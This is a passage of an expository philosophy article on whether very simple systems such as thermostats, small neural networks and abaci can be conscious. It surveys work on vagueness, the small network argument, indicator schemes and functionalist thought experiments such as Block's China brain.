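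Step 5 is the least secure. Simon goes through the candidates one by one and admits that he has no general principle that rules out the rest. For example, he considers a person gradually falling asleep and a person listening to ever quieter sounds until they can't tell whether they heard one. As described, both cases could involve experience stopping at an exact moment that the person can't identify. He also allows an exception for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes how matter behaves but leaves out its inner nature, which helps to constitute consciousness. If we had concepts for that inner nature, we might be able to describe borderline cases.

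Step 1 is also open to doubt. Simon accepts that what counts as borderline water may depend on a chemical fact that many competent speakers don't know. A materialist can likewise hold that "conscious" refers to some brain property whose borderline cases we would recognise if we knew what it was. Simon replies that even a complete list of the rules for using the word wouldn't let us infer facts about experience from physical facts. But a materialist who thinks the word works like "water" will expect the list to include a rule that allows this inference.

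### Goff's argument from dualism to panpsychism

Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, aims his argument at people who hold two popular views. One is property dualism, which treats consciousness as a non-physical property of physical things and includes Chalmers's naturalistic dualism. The other is that vagueness lies in language. On that theory the world contains only people of exact heights, and "tall" is vague because nobody has decided whether it means at least six feet or at least six feet one. The argument goes as follows:

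1. Property dualists base their view on the conceivability of zombies and on similar arguments.
2. Those arguments work only if our concept of consciousness is "transparent", meaning that it reveals what it is for something to be conscious.
3. If vagueness lies in language and a concept is both vague and transparent, we can work out its possible exact meanings just by thinking.
4. We can't find any for "conscious", except functional ones, which property dualists reject.
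5. So property dualists who locate vagueness in language must say that consciousness is never vague.
6. If so, and if people are conscious but pillars of salt aren't, a slight adjustment to one particle can sometimes make all the difference.
7. No basic law of nature is likely to be that finely tuned.
8. So these dualists should conclude that pillars of salt are conscious.

Goff explains transparency with the example of a sphere. Someone who thinks of a sphere as a shape whose surface is everywhere equally far from its centre knows what it is to be a sphere, but someone who thinks of being a sphere only as "David's favourite property" doesn't. If our concept of consciousness were like "David's favourite property", it might refer to a brain property without our realising it, and we could then conceive of zombies even if they were impossible.

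Goff takes the pillar of salt from the biblical story of Lot's wife and imagines God turning her into salt by adjusting one particle at a time. God could equally turn her into a thermostat, which would supply the missing members that premise 2 of the regress argument needs. Somewhere between the conscious woman and the unconscious pillar, there would have to be two almost identical objects, only one of which was conscious. Goff compares a law with this result to one that makes balloons turn pink only when they have a particular mix of three kinds of elastic and an exact thickness and width. If balloons behaved this way, we would look for a simpler law to explain it.

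But a single particle can also make a big difference under a simple law. The heavier pan on a pair of scales goes down, so one extra particle can decide which way evenly loaded scales tip, though the law includes no particular number of particles. A simple law of consciousness might likewise compare two quantities, or require some quantity to be above zero, and still give a sharp cut-off in Goff's series. Property dualists would have to say what the quantities were, but step 7 doesn't rule out such a law. The philosopher William Robinson, who replied to Goff in *A Wake Up Call*, also thinks we can avoid the conclusion, though he calls the challenge important.

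Goff's argument applies to large objects, but it doesn't commit a dualist to believing that a lone electron has experience. Goff doesn't find it arbitrary for a basic law to require, say, at least four particles. Many panpsychists instead hold that fundamental particles are conscious and tables aren't.

### Papineau on what the word refers to

David Papineau agrees that there can sometimes be no fact about whether something is conscious, but he doesn't think that consciousness fades gradually, the way hair thins. According to Schwitzgebel, Papineau thinks the word "conscious" may fit several material properties equally well. These are a type of brain activity, the functional role that this activity plays, and ways of representing the world or one's own mental states. In ordinary humans these properties occur together, so we have never had to choose which one the word refers to.

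Papineau compares our concept of consciousness to an Inuit word for whale oil. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked the same and did the same job. The word applied to the new oil if it meant anything with that look and use, but not if it meant a substance from whales. Papineau thinks there was probably no fact about which it meant. A silicon copy of a person would be a similar case, because it would share our functional organisation but not our biology.

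Antony objected in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) that Papineau's argument does not establish its conclusion. Schwitzgebel also doubts it, because pains, sights and thoughts seem to share one obvious property, and "conscious" refers to that property. Papineau adds that for the silicon copy itself "it is not vague how it is", which makes his view harder to accept. If there is a definite fact about how things are for the copy, that fact seems to be what we were asking about.

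### Schwitzgebel's case for a blurred border

Schwitzgebel argues for borderline cases by eliminating three alternatives: nothing is conscious, everything is, or there is a sharp line between what is conscious and what isn't. He sets aside the first two as highly counterintuitive and adds that they may not avoid the question of borderline cases. A panpsychist who thinks electrons are conscious still has to say which groups of electrons are. If every possible group is conscious, each particle in a person's body belongs to perhaps 10^(10^79) conscious systems.

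That leaves a sharp line or a blurred one. He rejects the sharp line mainly because the leading scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theory, for example, a state is conscious when information about it is widely available across the brain. Other theories base it on flexible learning or on feedback between brain areas. None of these theories gives a reason to set an exact threshold for, say, how widely available the information must be or how flexible the learning. A property based on a graded quantity can still have a sharp boundary, as "weighs more than a kilogram" does, but something has to fix the threshold.

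The change might be sudden, like water freezing, where a small drop in temperature alters many things at once. Schwitzgebel answers that we don't always find such a jump. People dream in several stages of sleep, and under anaesthesia different brain networks can change at different times. Animals' abilities also form something close to a continuum. Someone could still insist on a sudden change that had almost no effect on memory, attention or behaviour, but then consciousness would hardly matter to what creatures do. Even freezing isn't perfectly sharp, because it takes time.

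Alternatively, the line could fall between no experience and one "luminous penny" of it, too little to have noticeable effects. But it is hard to find an animal with so little. Lizards see a good deal, so if they are conscious, they presumably have more than a tiny grey dot of visual experience. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and eventually to something as simple as Chalmers's thermostat. Like Chalmers's descent, this argument assumes that experience roughly matches perception, and the same exceptions count against it. Schwitzgebel finds it odd, but not impossible, that an animal with good eyesight might have that little experience.

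He responds to the objection that nobody can imagine borderline consciousness by arguing that the demand to imagine it is contradictory. To imagine an experience is to imagine what it is like to have it, but by definition there isn't definitely anything it is like to be in a borderline state. He compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only definitely bald people. Nobody in view will be borderline bald, whether or not the crowd includes such people.

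The reply answers the demand to imagine such a state from the inside, but it doesn't show that borderline cases exist. That conclusion depends on the argument from graded properties. Schwitzgebel also considers a subtler objection, that no two clearly conscious states seem to differ in how close they are to the border, whereas of two bald men, the one with slightly more hair is closer. He answers that some vague words have many cases that all seem equally clear. Cars, bicycles and buses are all plainly vehicles, though a motor home without its wheels is a doubtful case. He also suggests, more tentatively, that less vivid or less widely available experiences might be closer to the border.

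He doesn't claim to know where the border lies. If consciousness requires the flexible learning that bees have and some simple sea slugs apparently lack, then land snails and slugs might be borderline cases. This matters for Chalmers's descent below the mouse, which starts by treating a slug as having a simple but definite experience. Another possible case is a picture shown very briefly before another image masks it. People usually see the picture consciously if it lasts 200 milliseconds and usually don't if it lasts 30. At some duration in between, they may neither definitely experience it nor definitely fail to.

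Engineers might also build borderline cases. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, a later essay by Schwitzgebel, describes a workspace that passes information to some of a machine's other processes but not all of them. A global workspace theorist could describe that design exactly and still have no definite answer about whether the machine was conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) is more cautious about whether consciousness can have borderline cases at all. He lists determinacy, the property of never having borderline cases, among ten features that may be essential to consciousness, and says we don't know which of the ten are.

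### Tye's two components

Michael Tye tries to keep both intuitions. As Schwitzgebel notes in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye had earlier defended the view that consciousness is vague, though not in detail. One of his examples was a listener who hears ever quieter sounds. He now rejects it because he thinks the listener is clearly conscious throughout, and only what they hear changes, until they are hearing silence.

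Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021) presents a paradox. If consciousness depends on brain states or functional organisation, it must be vague, because those are vague. But we can't conceive of a borderline case of consciousness, which suggests that it is sharp. The book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of earthworms, whose nervous systems are so rudimentary that nobody can say whether they are conscious. This may only mean that we can't find out, not that earthworms are a borderline case.

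Tye's solution is to divide consciousness into two components. The first, which he calls consciousness*, is a basic property of all matter and has no borderline cases. The second is the way the matter is arranged. Matter with consciousness* makes up a conscious creature only if its arrangement makes information available within the creature, roughly as workspace theories describe. Whether an arrangement does this can be vague, so an earthworm can be a borderline case of a conscious creature even though every particle in it definitely has consciousness*.

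Schwitzgebel objects that this adds a new fundamental property to nature merely to satisfy a test of imagination that we should reject. Even if we accept the test, the earthworm is still neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, which is what we could not imagine in the first place. Knowing that its particles have a sharp property doesn't help us imagine this, because the particles in a table have it too.

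### Verdicts on the thermostat

These positions have very different consequences for a thermostat, and some of them leave its status open:

| Position | Is a thermostat conscious? |
|---|---|
| Chalmers's *n* and *n* + 1 | Perhaps, unless a natural line falls at a very small number of elements |
| Antony and Simon | Definitely yes or definitely no, but their arguments don't settle which |
| Goff | Yes, for property dualists who locate vagueness in language |
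| Papineau | No, unless one of the properties the word might refer to is simple enough for a thermostat to have |
| Schwitzgebel | Presumably not, on most of the theories he discusses |
| Tye | No, although its matter has consciousness* |

Papineau's answer could change because one of his candidates for what "conscious" refers to is a way of representing the world. If the bend of a thermostat's metal strip represents the temperature in the relevant sense, the thermostat has that property, and there may be no fact about whether "conscious" applies to it.

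A blurred border is enough to defeat the regress argument, because we then can't rely on premise 3 all the way down the series. To show that the thermostat lies beyond the border, we also need to know which graded property matters and how much of it is enough. A thermostat sends one signal to one switch, so it has nothing much like a workspace. But it has a little feedback, since the heater warms the air that bends the strip. A theory that bases consciousness on feedback has to explain why that small amount doesn't make the thermostat at least a borderline case.

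## Functional criteria and the smallest networks that meet them

Neuroscientists have proposed many properties as the one that matters for consciousness, and feedback is among them. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, object that such properties are very easy to produce. For each of the models they considered, they describe a tiny network of neurons that has the proposed property but, they think, isn't conscious. The argument runs as follows:

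1. According to some theory, every system with property F is conscious.
2. A network of a few neurons has F.
3. That network isn't conscious.
4. So the theory is false.

Like Shevlin's argument about easily built machines, this argument does not need a series of ever simpler systems. It mostly requires checking premise 2 for each theory. Premise 3 rests on intuition, and Herzog and colleagues describe the networks only as ones "to which one would not like to assign consciousness".

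### From two neurons to nine

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme argues that consciousness depends on recurrent processing. In his account, when someone looks at a scene, signals first pass forward through the visual areas of the brain without producing any experience, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Two neurons that send signals to each other form a recurrent system, so if recurrence is enough for consciousness, the pair is conscious.

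Other researchers propose that neurons responding to different features of an object fire in step, and that this shared rhythm binds the features into a single conscious percept. Three interconnected neurons can fire in step, so a network that small could meet a criterion based on timing alone.

In Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory, the brain compares sensory input with expectations from memory. When the two match, their signals strengthen each other, producing a resonance that lasts a few hundred milliseconds. Herzog and colleagues count seven neurons for a minimal version. Three receive the input, three more compete until one wins, and the seventh controls how closely the expectation must match the input. This network can learn and hold an item in working memory. Grossberg claims that all conscious states are resonances but does not claim the converse, so he can accept the network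 as a minimal version of his theory and still deny that it has any experience.

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë hold that perceiving is something an animal does. To feel that a sponge is soft, for example, is to be ready for the way it will give under one's fingers. On this view, perception is a closed loop of acting and sensing, so the smallest network that perceives is a thermostat with two neurons. The first neuron senses the temperature and drives the second, which switches the heater. The signal only runs forward inside the device, and the loop closes when the heater warms the air around the first neuron.

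O'Regan and Noë also include attention and planning in their account, and a thermostat has neither. A practised driver handles most of a journey automatically and becomes conscious of a traffic sign only when it matters for planning the route. Herzog and colleagues reply that a network can have attention if it gets one extra input from a second group of neurons, which can also be very small.

Their largest network is designed to meet a 1998 proposal by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, who looked for a group of neurons that is only loosely connected to the rest of the brain and has a rich repertoire of internal states. The minimal network has nine neurons in three groups of three, with weak links between the groups. Weakening the links makes each group more distinct, so the index of grouping can be raised without limit.

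Herzog and colleagues suppose that each neuron has a state of *p* bits, which gives 2^*p* possible states. The three neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in another 50, on the third in another 25, and so on. Since 100 + 50 + 25 + … never reaches 200, the group can agree on any number of bits in less than 200 milliseconds.

This is possible in principle, but real neurons are too slow for it. With 20 bits, each neuron has about a million states, and the last vote has to finish in 200/2^20 milliseconds, or about a fifth of a microsecond. A neuron needs roughly a millisecond to fire once, so real neurons would handle about seven bits, or 128 states. The example also moves the complexity inside the units. There are only nine neurons, but with a million states each, they aren't simple by Chalmers's way of counting states. The network is still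 a problem for a theory that relies on a mathematical measure alone, because the measure doesn't restrict what the units are like.

### Adding cognition or size

Herzog and colleagues use a basic calculator to answer the possible objection that these networks lack experience because they can't do anything clever. A calculator works out the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without consciousness. This is only a presumption, because whether a calculator has experience is part of what the regress argument puts in question.

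Evidence from people doesn't have this weakness. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, cite experiments in which people processed the meaning of words without consciously seeing them and expert chess players analysed positions unconsciously. A brain can therefore carry out fairly demanding cognition without experiencing it, even while conscious of other things.

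Herzog and colleagues test whether size alone matters by imagining a line of 10^10 neurons, each connected only to its left and right neighbours. The line has more than a tenth as many neurons as a human brain, but there is no obvious reason to think it is more capable of consciousness than a line of three. Doerig and colleagues add that if all the neurons in a network of millions do the same thing, the network behaves just like a single neuron.

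These examples show that having many neurons isn't enough for consciousness, though it might still be necessary, along with the right connections between them. But complex behavior over time doesn't require many neurons. Three neurons, each described by one nonlinear equation, can settle into a steady state, oscillate or behave chaotically, depending on how they affect one another.

### Workspaces, higher-order states and predictions

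Doerig and colleagues extend the argument to three more leading theories. In global workspace theory, specialised processes compete, and a workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. As a minimal case, Doerig and colleagues give two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace.

Four neurons are enough to build a simple global workspace. One outer neuron responds to light and the other to sound, and each drives its own central neuron. Each central neuron excites itself, so it keeps firing for a while, and inhibits the other, so only one can be active at a time. Both central neurons send signals back to both outer ones. When a light flashes, the central "light" neuron starts firing and continues after the flash ends, and its signal reaches the outer sound neuron. If a light and a sound arrive together, the stronger signal suppresses the other. The network therefore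 has competition, a centre that holds one item at a time, and a broadcast to the rest of the network, which consists of only two neurons.

Workspaces may also exist in systems that few people expect to have experiences. Doerig and colleagues think one could describe the immune system as having the same structure.

Higher-order theories require the system to represent its own state. When one image masks another, for example, a person usually represents themselves as seeing only the mask, and so is conscious only of the mask. If any representation of one's own state will do, a two-stage program is enough. The first stage registers "hot", and the second registers that the first is registering "hot". If the second stage has to be a thought in the ordinary human sense, no tiny network qualifies. But then we need to know what makes something a thought before we can apply the theory to other animals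 or machines.

Predictive processing theorists hold that the brain keeps a model of the causes of its sensations, uses it to predict what comes next, and corrects it when a prediction fails. On this view, a person experiences the content of the model. Doerig and colleagues argue that if simple mechanisms like those in the classic computer models count as predictive processing, small networks can do it too. In a two-unit network, for example, one unit can hold a prediction of 20 °C while the other compares it with a reading of 18 °C and sends back half the error. The prediction drops to 19, then 18.5, then 18.25, approaching the reading.

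Nobody has to build all of these systems specially. On a generous reading, some already exist in household devices:

| Theory | Smallest system | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | 2 neurons, each driving the other | a common type of memory cell in calculators, in which two circuits hold each other in place |
| Synchrony | 3 connected neurons firing in step | a calculator's chip, whose parts switch in time with a clock |
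| Sensorimotor | 2 neurons, a sensor and a switch | a thermostat |
| Higher-order | a two-stage program | a calculator that detects and reports its own errors |
| Predictive processing | 2 units, a prediction and an error | a thermostat that learns how fast a room warms up |
| Global workspace | about 4 neurons | none of the three devices |
| Adaptive resonance | 7 neurons | none of the three devices |
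| Tononi and Edelman's complexity | 9 neurons | none of the three devices |

The abacus doesn't qualify under any of these theories, because its beads send no signals to one another.

Attention schema theory is harder to satisfy with a small network. Its supporters explain consciousness by the brain's model of its own attention, and Doerig and colleagues accept that such a model probably needs a reasonably complex system. But they also think the theory doesn't yet specify what counts as modelling attention, and that small networks might qualify under a simple definition. More generally, they think that somebody can build a tiny version of a mechanism if a theorist describes it precisely, and that a vague description leaves no way to tell which systems other than humans have the mechanism.

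### Necessary but not sufficient

Herzog and colleagues conclude that attention, recurrence and complexity are often necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, just as bread needs flour but also other ingredients. This answers the small network argument by giving up premise 1, but it leaves the theory incomplete. Doerig and colleagues point out that the additional ingredients may explain more than the original mechanism does.

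A necessary condition is more useful than a sufficient one, though, for deciding whether a thermostat is conscious. If consciousness requires a workspace, a thermostat isn't conscious, even if a workspace alone isn't enough for consciousness. The workspace would then be the missing property that Chalmers asked for. The small network argument doesn't undermine this use of a theory, because it applies only to claims of sufficiency.

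It is hard to show that a condition is necessary for every kind of experience, because the evidence comes mostly from people and other animals with similar brains. For example, experimenters have found that suppressing recurrent processing abolishes conscious vision, and that activity spreads further through the cortex when people consciously see a masked picture than when they don't. We can learn from these results what conscious vision needs in brains like ours, but a much simpler experience in a differently built system might not need the same things.

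### Restricting a theory to brains like ours

A theorist could also say that the proposed mechanism is sufficient for consciousness in human brains and make no claim about tiny networks. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, calls this the cautious reading of global workspace theory, a term she takes from Birch. On this reading, a global broadcast is enough for consciousness in healthy adults, while on the ambitious reading, a capacity for global broadcast and specialised processes that compete for a workspace are together evidence of consciousness in any system.

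The cautious reading doesn't imply that the four-neuron workspace is conscious. But it doesn't imply anything about mice or slugs either, so we can't use it to find where the regress argument goes wrong.

Doerig and colleagues support this point with a medical case. One man's brain scans showed greatly reduced brain volume, yet he lived a normal life and was as conscious as anyone else. A theory that refers only to the usual human anatomy can't easily account for him. Its supporters can say that another part of his brain does the same job, but then they have to describe the job without naming the usual part. Doerig and colleagues draw a comparison with Microsoft Word, which runs on different computers with different underlying code. Knowing how it works on one computer isn't enough to work out which others could run it.

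### Adding life

Seth defends what he calls biological naturalism, the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. This view rules out thermostats, calculators and abacuses, whatever their internal connections. He points out that some biological functions, such as digestion, circulation and metabolism, necessarily involve particular materials. A machine can't digest food merely by running the right program. If experience depends on a function of this kind, a network can have the right pattern of signals and still lack experience.

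This dividing line doesn't depend on size, and it isn't arbitrary if experience needs something like metabolism. A functionalist will reply that metabolism may only keep the brain running, as electricity keeps a calculator running, without being part of what makes the brain conscious.

Even if Seth is right, his view answers only part of the small network argument. The argument's networks consist of neurons, and real neurons are alive. Two neurons in a dish that drive each other have both recurrence and metabolism. Seth needn't call them conscious, because he doesn't claim that every living system is. But life then becomes one more necessary condition, and the regress argument can start again among living things, from a slug down to a bacterium. His view would settle the question for present-day thermostats but not for slugs. He also allows that life need not be carbon-based, which leaves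 open whether engineers could one day build an artefact that counts as alive.

### Accepting that small networks are conscious

According to Herzog and colleagues, Lamme accepts that small recurrent networks have a tiny amount of consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory also accept that two neurons can be conscious. Herzog and colleagues call this a kind of panpsychism, but it differs from the view that experience is a basic feature of everything. On Lamme's theory, experience depends on a system being organised in a particular way, and a purely feedforward system has no experience.

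Doerig and colleagues object that no data could show which small systems are conscious. Scientists test theories of consciousness on cases such as masking, where people can report whether they saw an image. There are no comparable cases for small networks, so any rule for deciding which of them are conscious would be arbitrary without some other argument for it.

This objection also weakens the small network argument. If no data bear on whether a tiny network is conscious, then no data support premise 3, that it isn't conscious. The argument therefore can't refute a theory on its own. It can only require the theory's supporters to either accept that tiny networks are conscious or explain what else consciousness needs.

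If a network of fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, and Lamme would need a rule for which of them is the person. Joining two small conscious networks raises the same problem.

### Complexity thresholds

Albantakis, who works on integrated information theory, argues that a complete theory of consciousness would give necessary and sufficient conditions that researchers could check in a wide range of physical systems. Some system must be the simplest one that meets them, and the theory then implies that this system is conscious, however strange that seems. She grants that nobody can confirm this directly, and thinks we can only test a theory on ourselves and then trust it for other systems.

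She considers it unscientific to add a requirement for minimum size, minimum complexity or biological material just to avoid an uncomfortable result, if the requirement explains nothing else. The rule is fair, and it doesn't count against Seth if he has independent reasons to think that life matters.

Her argument doesn't imply that the simplest conscious system is small. If the conditions are demanding enough, the simplest system that meets them could have a million parts. Two neurons are enough for recurrence only because recurrence is easy to achieve. She also assumes that it either feels like something to be a system or it doesn't. If Schwitzgebel is right that consciousness has borderline cases, a complete theory might imply only that a range of simple systems are borderline, without picking out the simplest conscious one.

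Thresholds aren't always arbitrary. A lump of uranium below a certain mass can't sustain a nuclear chain reaction, because too many neutrons escape through its surface before they split another atom. Physicists can calculate this critical mass from their theory, so they don't have to add it as a separate assumption. A complexity threshold for consciousness would be equally justified if it followed from a theory in the same way.

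Workspace theorists might look for one in "ignition", the sudden amplification of a signal as it takes over the workspace. But even a very small network can switch abruptly from one stable pattern to another, so they would have to explain why the relevant kind of ignition needs more neurons.

Albantakis finds that proponents of global workspace theory have so far mostly resisted calling small workspaces conscious, but haven't explained what these lack. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues wrote in 1998 that their simple model wasn't an exhaustive description of a conscious workspace, which leaves open what else one would need. The theory also has no rule for how the experience of a large workspace differs from that of a small one, or for which of several overlapping workspaces counts as conscious.

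Lenore and Manuel Blum have gone further than most by offering a deliberately simple formal model, the Conscious Turing Machine, as a minimal conscious system. They connect the feeling of consciousness with the machine's inner language, but haven't yet worked out the details of that language.

### A theory that declines to add a threshold

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, proposes a theory that could make very simple systems conscious and accepts the result. Causal liability theory concerns processes that have to live with the consequences of what they do. It has four conditions:

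1. The later states of the process arise from its earlier states through an unbroken physical chain.
2. The process itself settles which of several possible things happens next, even if something outside triggers it.
3. The way it settles this affects how it settles later cases.
4. These consequences stay within the same continuing process and don't pass to a replacement.

Khadangi conjectures that meeting all four criteria is necessary and sufficient for a minimal kind of experience. A bacterium might meet them, and so might a simple controller that keeps learning. If they do, they are conscious on this theory, and Khadangi won't add a complexity threshold to exclude them without independent evidence for one. Khadangi also accepts that a single organism could contain several conscious subjects.

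Khadangi argues that a conventional thermostat fails because its switching need not change the organisation that produces its later switching, and because an equivalent unit could replace it without interrupting any history it had built up.

Neither reason seems to follow from the four conditions. The thermostat described at the start has a trace of memory, so switching on below 19 °C changes how it responds at 20 °C a few minutes later. This seems to meet the third condition, since Khadangi states that the change can be temporary and needn't involve learning. The thermostat arguably meets the second condition too, because the room's temperature alone doesn't determine what it does at 20 °C.

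Being replaceable doesn't rule a thermostat out, because Khadangi insists elsewhere that a spare copy makes no difference unless it takes over. If a thermostat stays on the same wall for thirty years, no other unit takes over its history. Khadangi could require a deeper kind of self-change, which the reference to a thermostat's organisation suggests. But that would add a fifth condition or tighten the third, and it would need a justification beyond excluding thermostats.

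### Indicator schemes

To avoid relying on a single theory, some researchers list indicators, which are features that various theories associate with consciousness, and check which ones a system has. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses 37 indicators at five levels: a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its self-maintenance as an organism and its dealings with its environment. A statistical model gives a probability of consciousness for each level, then averages the five, weighting each by how likely the user thinks that level is to be the one that matters.

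They grant a thermostat two of the 37 indicators, and only "with considerable charity". It scales its responses appropriately, and it carries out homeostatic regulation of a kind, meaning it keeps something steady. In the model, the thermostat's probability is 0.000, a fly's is 0.913, and a healthy adult human's is 1.000, assuming the human has all 37 indicators. Changing the weights on the levels changes the fly's result but not the human's or the thermostat's. They say they fabricated the indicator settings in these examples for illustration.

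Chandaria and colleagues present the human and the thermostat as checks on the model's face validity. This is reasonable, because a model that gave the thermostat 0.4 would need revision. But the checks aren't evidence about thermostats, since everyone involved knew in advance which answers would pass.

The result was also hard to avoid once the thermostat had only two indicators, because even weak evidence produces it if there are enough pieces. To use invented numbers, suppose that we begin with even odds, that each missing indicator cuts the odds by a quarter, and that each present one raises them by a third. With 35 missing and two present, the odds are 0.75^33, or about 1 in 13,000, which rounds to 0.000.

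The published model is more complicated than this, but it too treats the indicators at each level as separate pieces of evidence. A thermostat lacks most of them because it has nothing like a nervous system or a living body, so the model may count that one fact many times. Chandaria and colleagues also warn that an indicator should count neither for nor against a system to which it can't apply. Yet some of their behavioural indicators are conversational tests, and they mark a thermostat as failing these even though it can't take part in a conversation.

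How much each indicator counts is also a choice. Chandaria and colleagues took their ratings from Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model and converted them so that each indicator counts for more than it did there. The original model produced a much milder result for the large language models of 2024, lowering the median probability that they were conscious from 0.17 to 0.08. Rethink Priorities considered this evidence against consciousness, but not decisive.

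Someone who accepts Chalmers's unrestricted principle would reject the thermostat's score anyway and take the missing indicators to show only that the thermostat's experience is simple.

A tiny system with many indicators would be a harder test for the scheme. The seven computational indicators include recurrence, information integration, a world model, a self-model, competition for attention and metacognition (monitoring one's own mental processes). The four-neuron workspace and the two-stage program suggest that minimal versions of several of these need only a handful of units, so an engineer could perhaps fit most of them into a network of a few dozen units. If the scheme gave this network a high probability at the computational level, the small network argument would apply again. Denying that the network has the indicators because it is too simple would mean using a complexity threshold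 without saying where it lies or what justifies it.

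## Running a mind on an abacus

An abacus uses only simple operations, but unlike a nine-neuron network, it can have many parts. Simple operations put almost no limit on what a machine can do, provided it has enough beads and performs enough operations in the right order.

### Lambek's infinite abacus

The mathematician Joachim Lambek proved this for an idealised abacus. His paper *How to Program an Infinite Abacus* (1961) describes a device with as many holes as needed and an unlimited supply of identical beads. The number in a hole is the number of beads there, with no separate columns for tens and units like those on a Japanese abacus.

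A program uses two kinds of instruction. One adds a bead to a given hole and names the next instruction. The other removes a bead if the hole has one, and names two next instructions, one to follow if there was a bead and one to follow if the hole was already empty. For example, this program adds the contents of hole A to hole B:

1. Take a bead from A. If there was one, go to 2. If A was empty, stop.
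2. Put a bead into B. Go to 1.

To add 3 and 2, the user starts with three beads in A and two in B:

| Step | Instruction | Beads in A | Beads in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | Take from A | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Put into B | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Take from A | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Put into B | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | Take from A | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | Put into B | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | A is empty, so stop | 0 | 5 |

The user doesn't need to know that 3 + 2 = 5, or even how to count. But the method is very slow. Moving *x* beads takes 2*x* + 1 steps, so adding a million at one step per second would take 23 days.

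Longer programs use shorter ones as parts. For example, a program can multiply by adding the same number repeatedly. Lambek shows how to write a program for every "recursive function", meaning any function that can be built from adding one and a few other trivial operations by combining them, repeating them and searching for the smallest number that passes a test. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute exactly the same functions.

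The computer scientist Marvin Minsky discovered such machines independently, according to *An appreciation of Jim Lambek at McGill*. His version has registers instead of holes. *Counter machine* lists essentially the same two instructions for it: add one to a register, or subtract one, jumping to another instruction if the register is already empty.

Lambek also describes a universal program, which takes the code number of any other program and an input, and produces the result that the other program would have produced. Someone could therefore learn a single list of instructions and run any program by representing its code number and input with beads. Ordinary computers are similarly flexible. *An informal arithmetical approach to computability and computation* (Melzak, 1961) notes that most of them would be equivalent to a universal Turing machine if they had unlimited storage.

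### Hardware and organisation

A functionalist who believes that running a certain program is enough for consciousness can't object that beads are too simple to run it. Chalmers holds that only functional organisation matters, and he accepts the same kind of conclusion even for beer cans and ping-pong balls. To describe a functional organisation, we list a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs.

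Lambek's theorem guarantees only that an abacus can produce the right outputs, and a functionalist may also care about how it produces them. But a programmer could also reproduce much of the brain's organisation by giving each neuron its own hole and updating the holes in step with the neurons. Someone could still object that the holes affect one another only through one pair of hands, whereas neurons act on one another directly.

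Functionalists can exclude the short program that a real abacus user or a pocket calculator runs. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes a drinks machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and has two states. In the first it is waiting for ten cents, and in the second it has received a nickel and is waiting for five more. We could call these states "wanting a dime" and "wanting a nickel", but no functionalist thinks that the machine wants anything. Functionalists attribute wants only to systems with far more complicated machine tables.

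Block also describes a machine that meets a functional definition of pain. The definition starts from a small theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. It replaces "pain" and "worry" with "a first state" and "a second state", so anything is in pain if it is in a first state that skin damage causes, and that causes both an "ouch" and a second state that wrinkles the brow. An engineer could easily build such a machine from artificial skin, a movable brow and a tape recording, and it presumably wouldn't feel pain. A functionalist can respond with a more detailed theory, but has to say how much detail is enough.

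The regress argument can use two series of systems. In one, the organisation stays the same while the hardware changes from neurons to chips, people and finally beads. In the other, the organisation gets simpler, from a human to a mouse, a slug and a thermostat. Functionalists can accept that consciousness survives every step in the first series and still look for a point in the second where it ends. Someone who thinks, like Seth, that only living things are conscious would say that consciousness ends in the first series as soon as the hardware is no longer alive.

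To decide where to stop in the second series, we have to consider the organisation of the instructions and the beads together, because counting instructions isn't enough. With the universal program, the beads hold the details of the mind, so a short list of instructions could run a very complicated one.

### Leibniz's mill

In his *Monadology* of 1714, Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive. He argued that if we enlarged it until we could walk inside, as into a mill, we would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. He concluded that perception belongs to simple substances and that no machine could produce it.

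As with the thermostat, the usual reply is that we wouldn't find a perception by looking inside a brain either. Nor would we see an addition inside an enlarged calculator, because the addition consists in how the settings of many switches depend on their earlier settings. A defender of Leibniz can answer that an engineer could work out from the switches that the calculator adds, but no amount of study would seem to show that the mill perceives.

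This answer has some force, but it applies to neurons as much as to gears. It supports the view that we can't explain experience mechanically, without giving any reason to think that a brain has experience and a mill doesn't.

### Block's nation of people

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, imagines a human-like body with a hollow head. The head contains lights connected to the sense organs, buttons connected to the nerves that control movement, and a group of little men. A card on the wall shows the system's current state. Each man handles one square of a machine table that describes a whole person. For example, when the card shows "G" and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". The thermostat's table has 15 squares, so 15 men could run a thermostat the same way.

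Block then replaces the little men with the population of China, which he takes to be a billion. They communicate with each other and with the body by radio, and satellites display the current state. For an hour, the nation controls the body just as the person's brain would. Philosophers often describe each citizen as playing the part of a neuron instead. Chalmers's version also uses radios, and he notes that it would need ten or a hundred times as many people.

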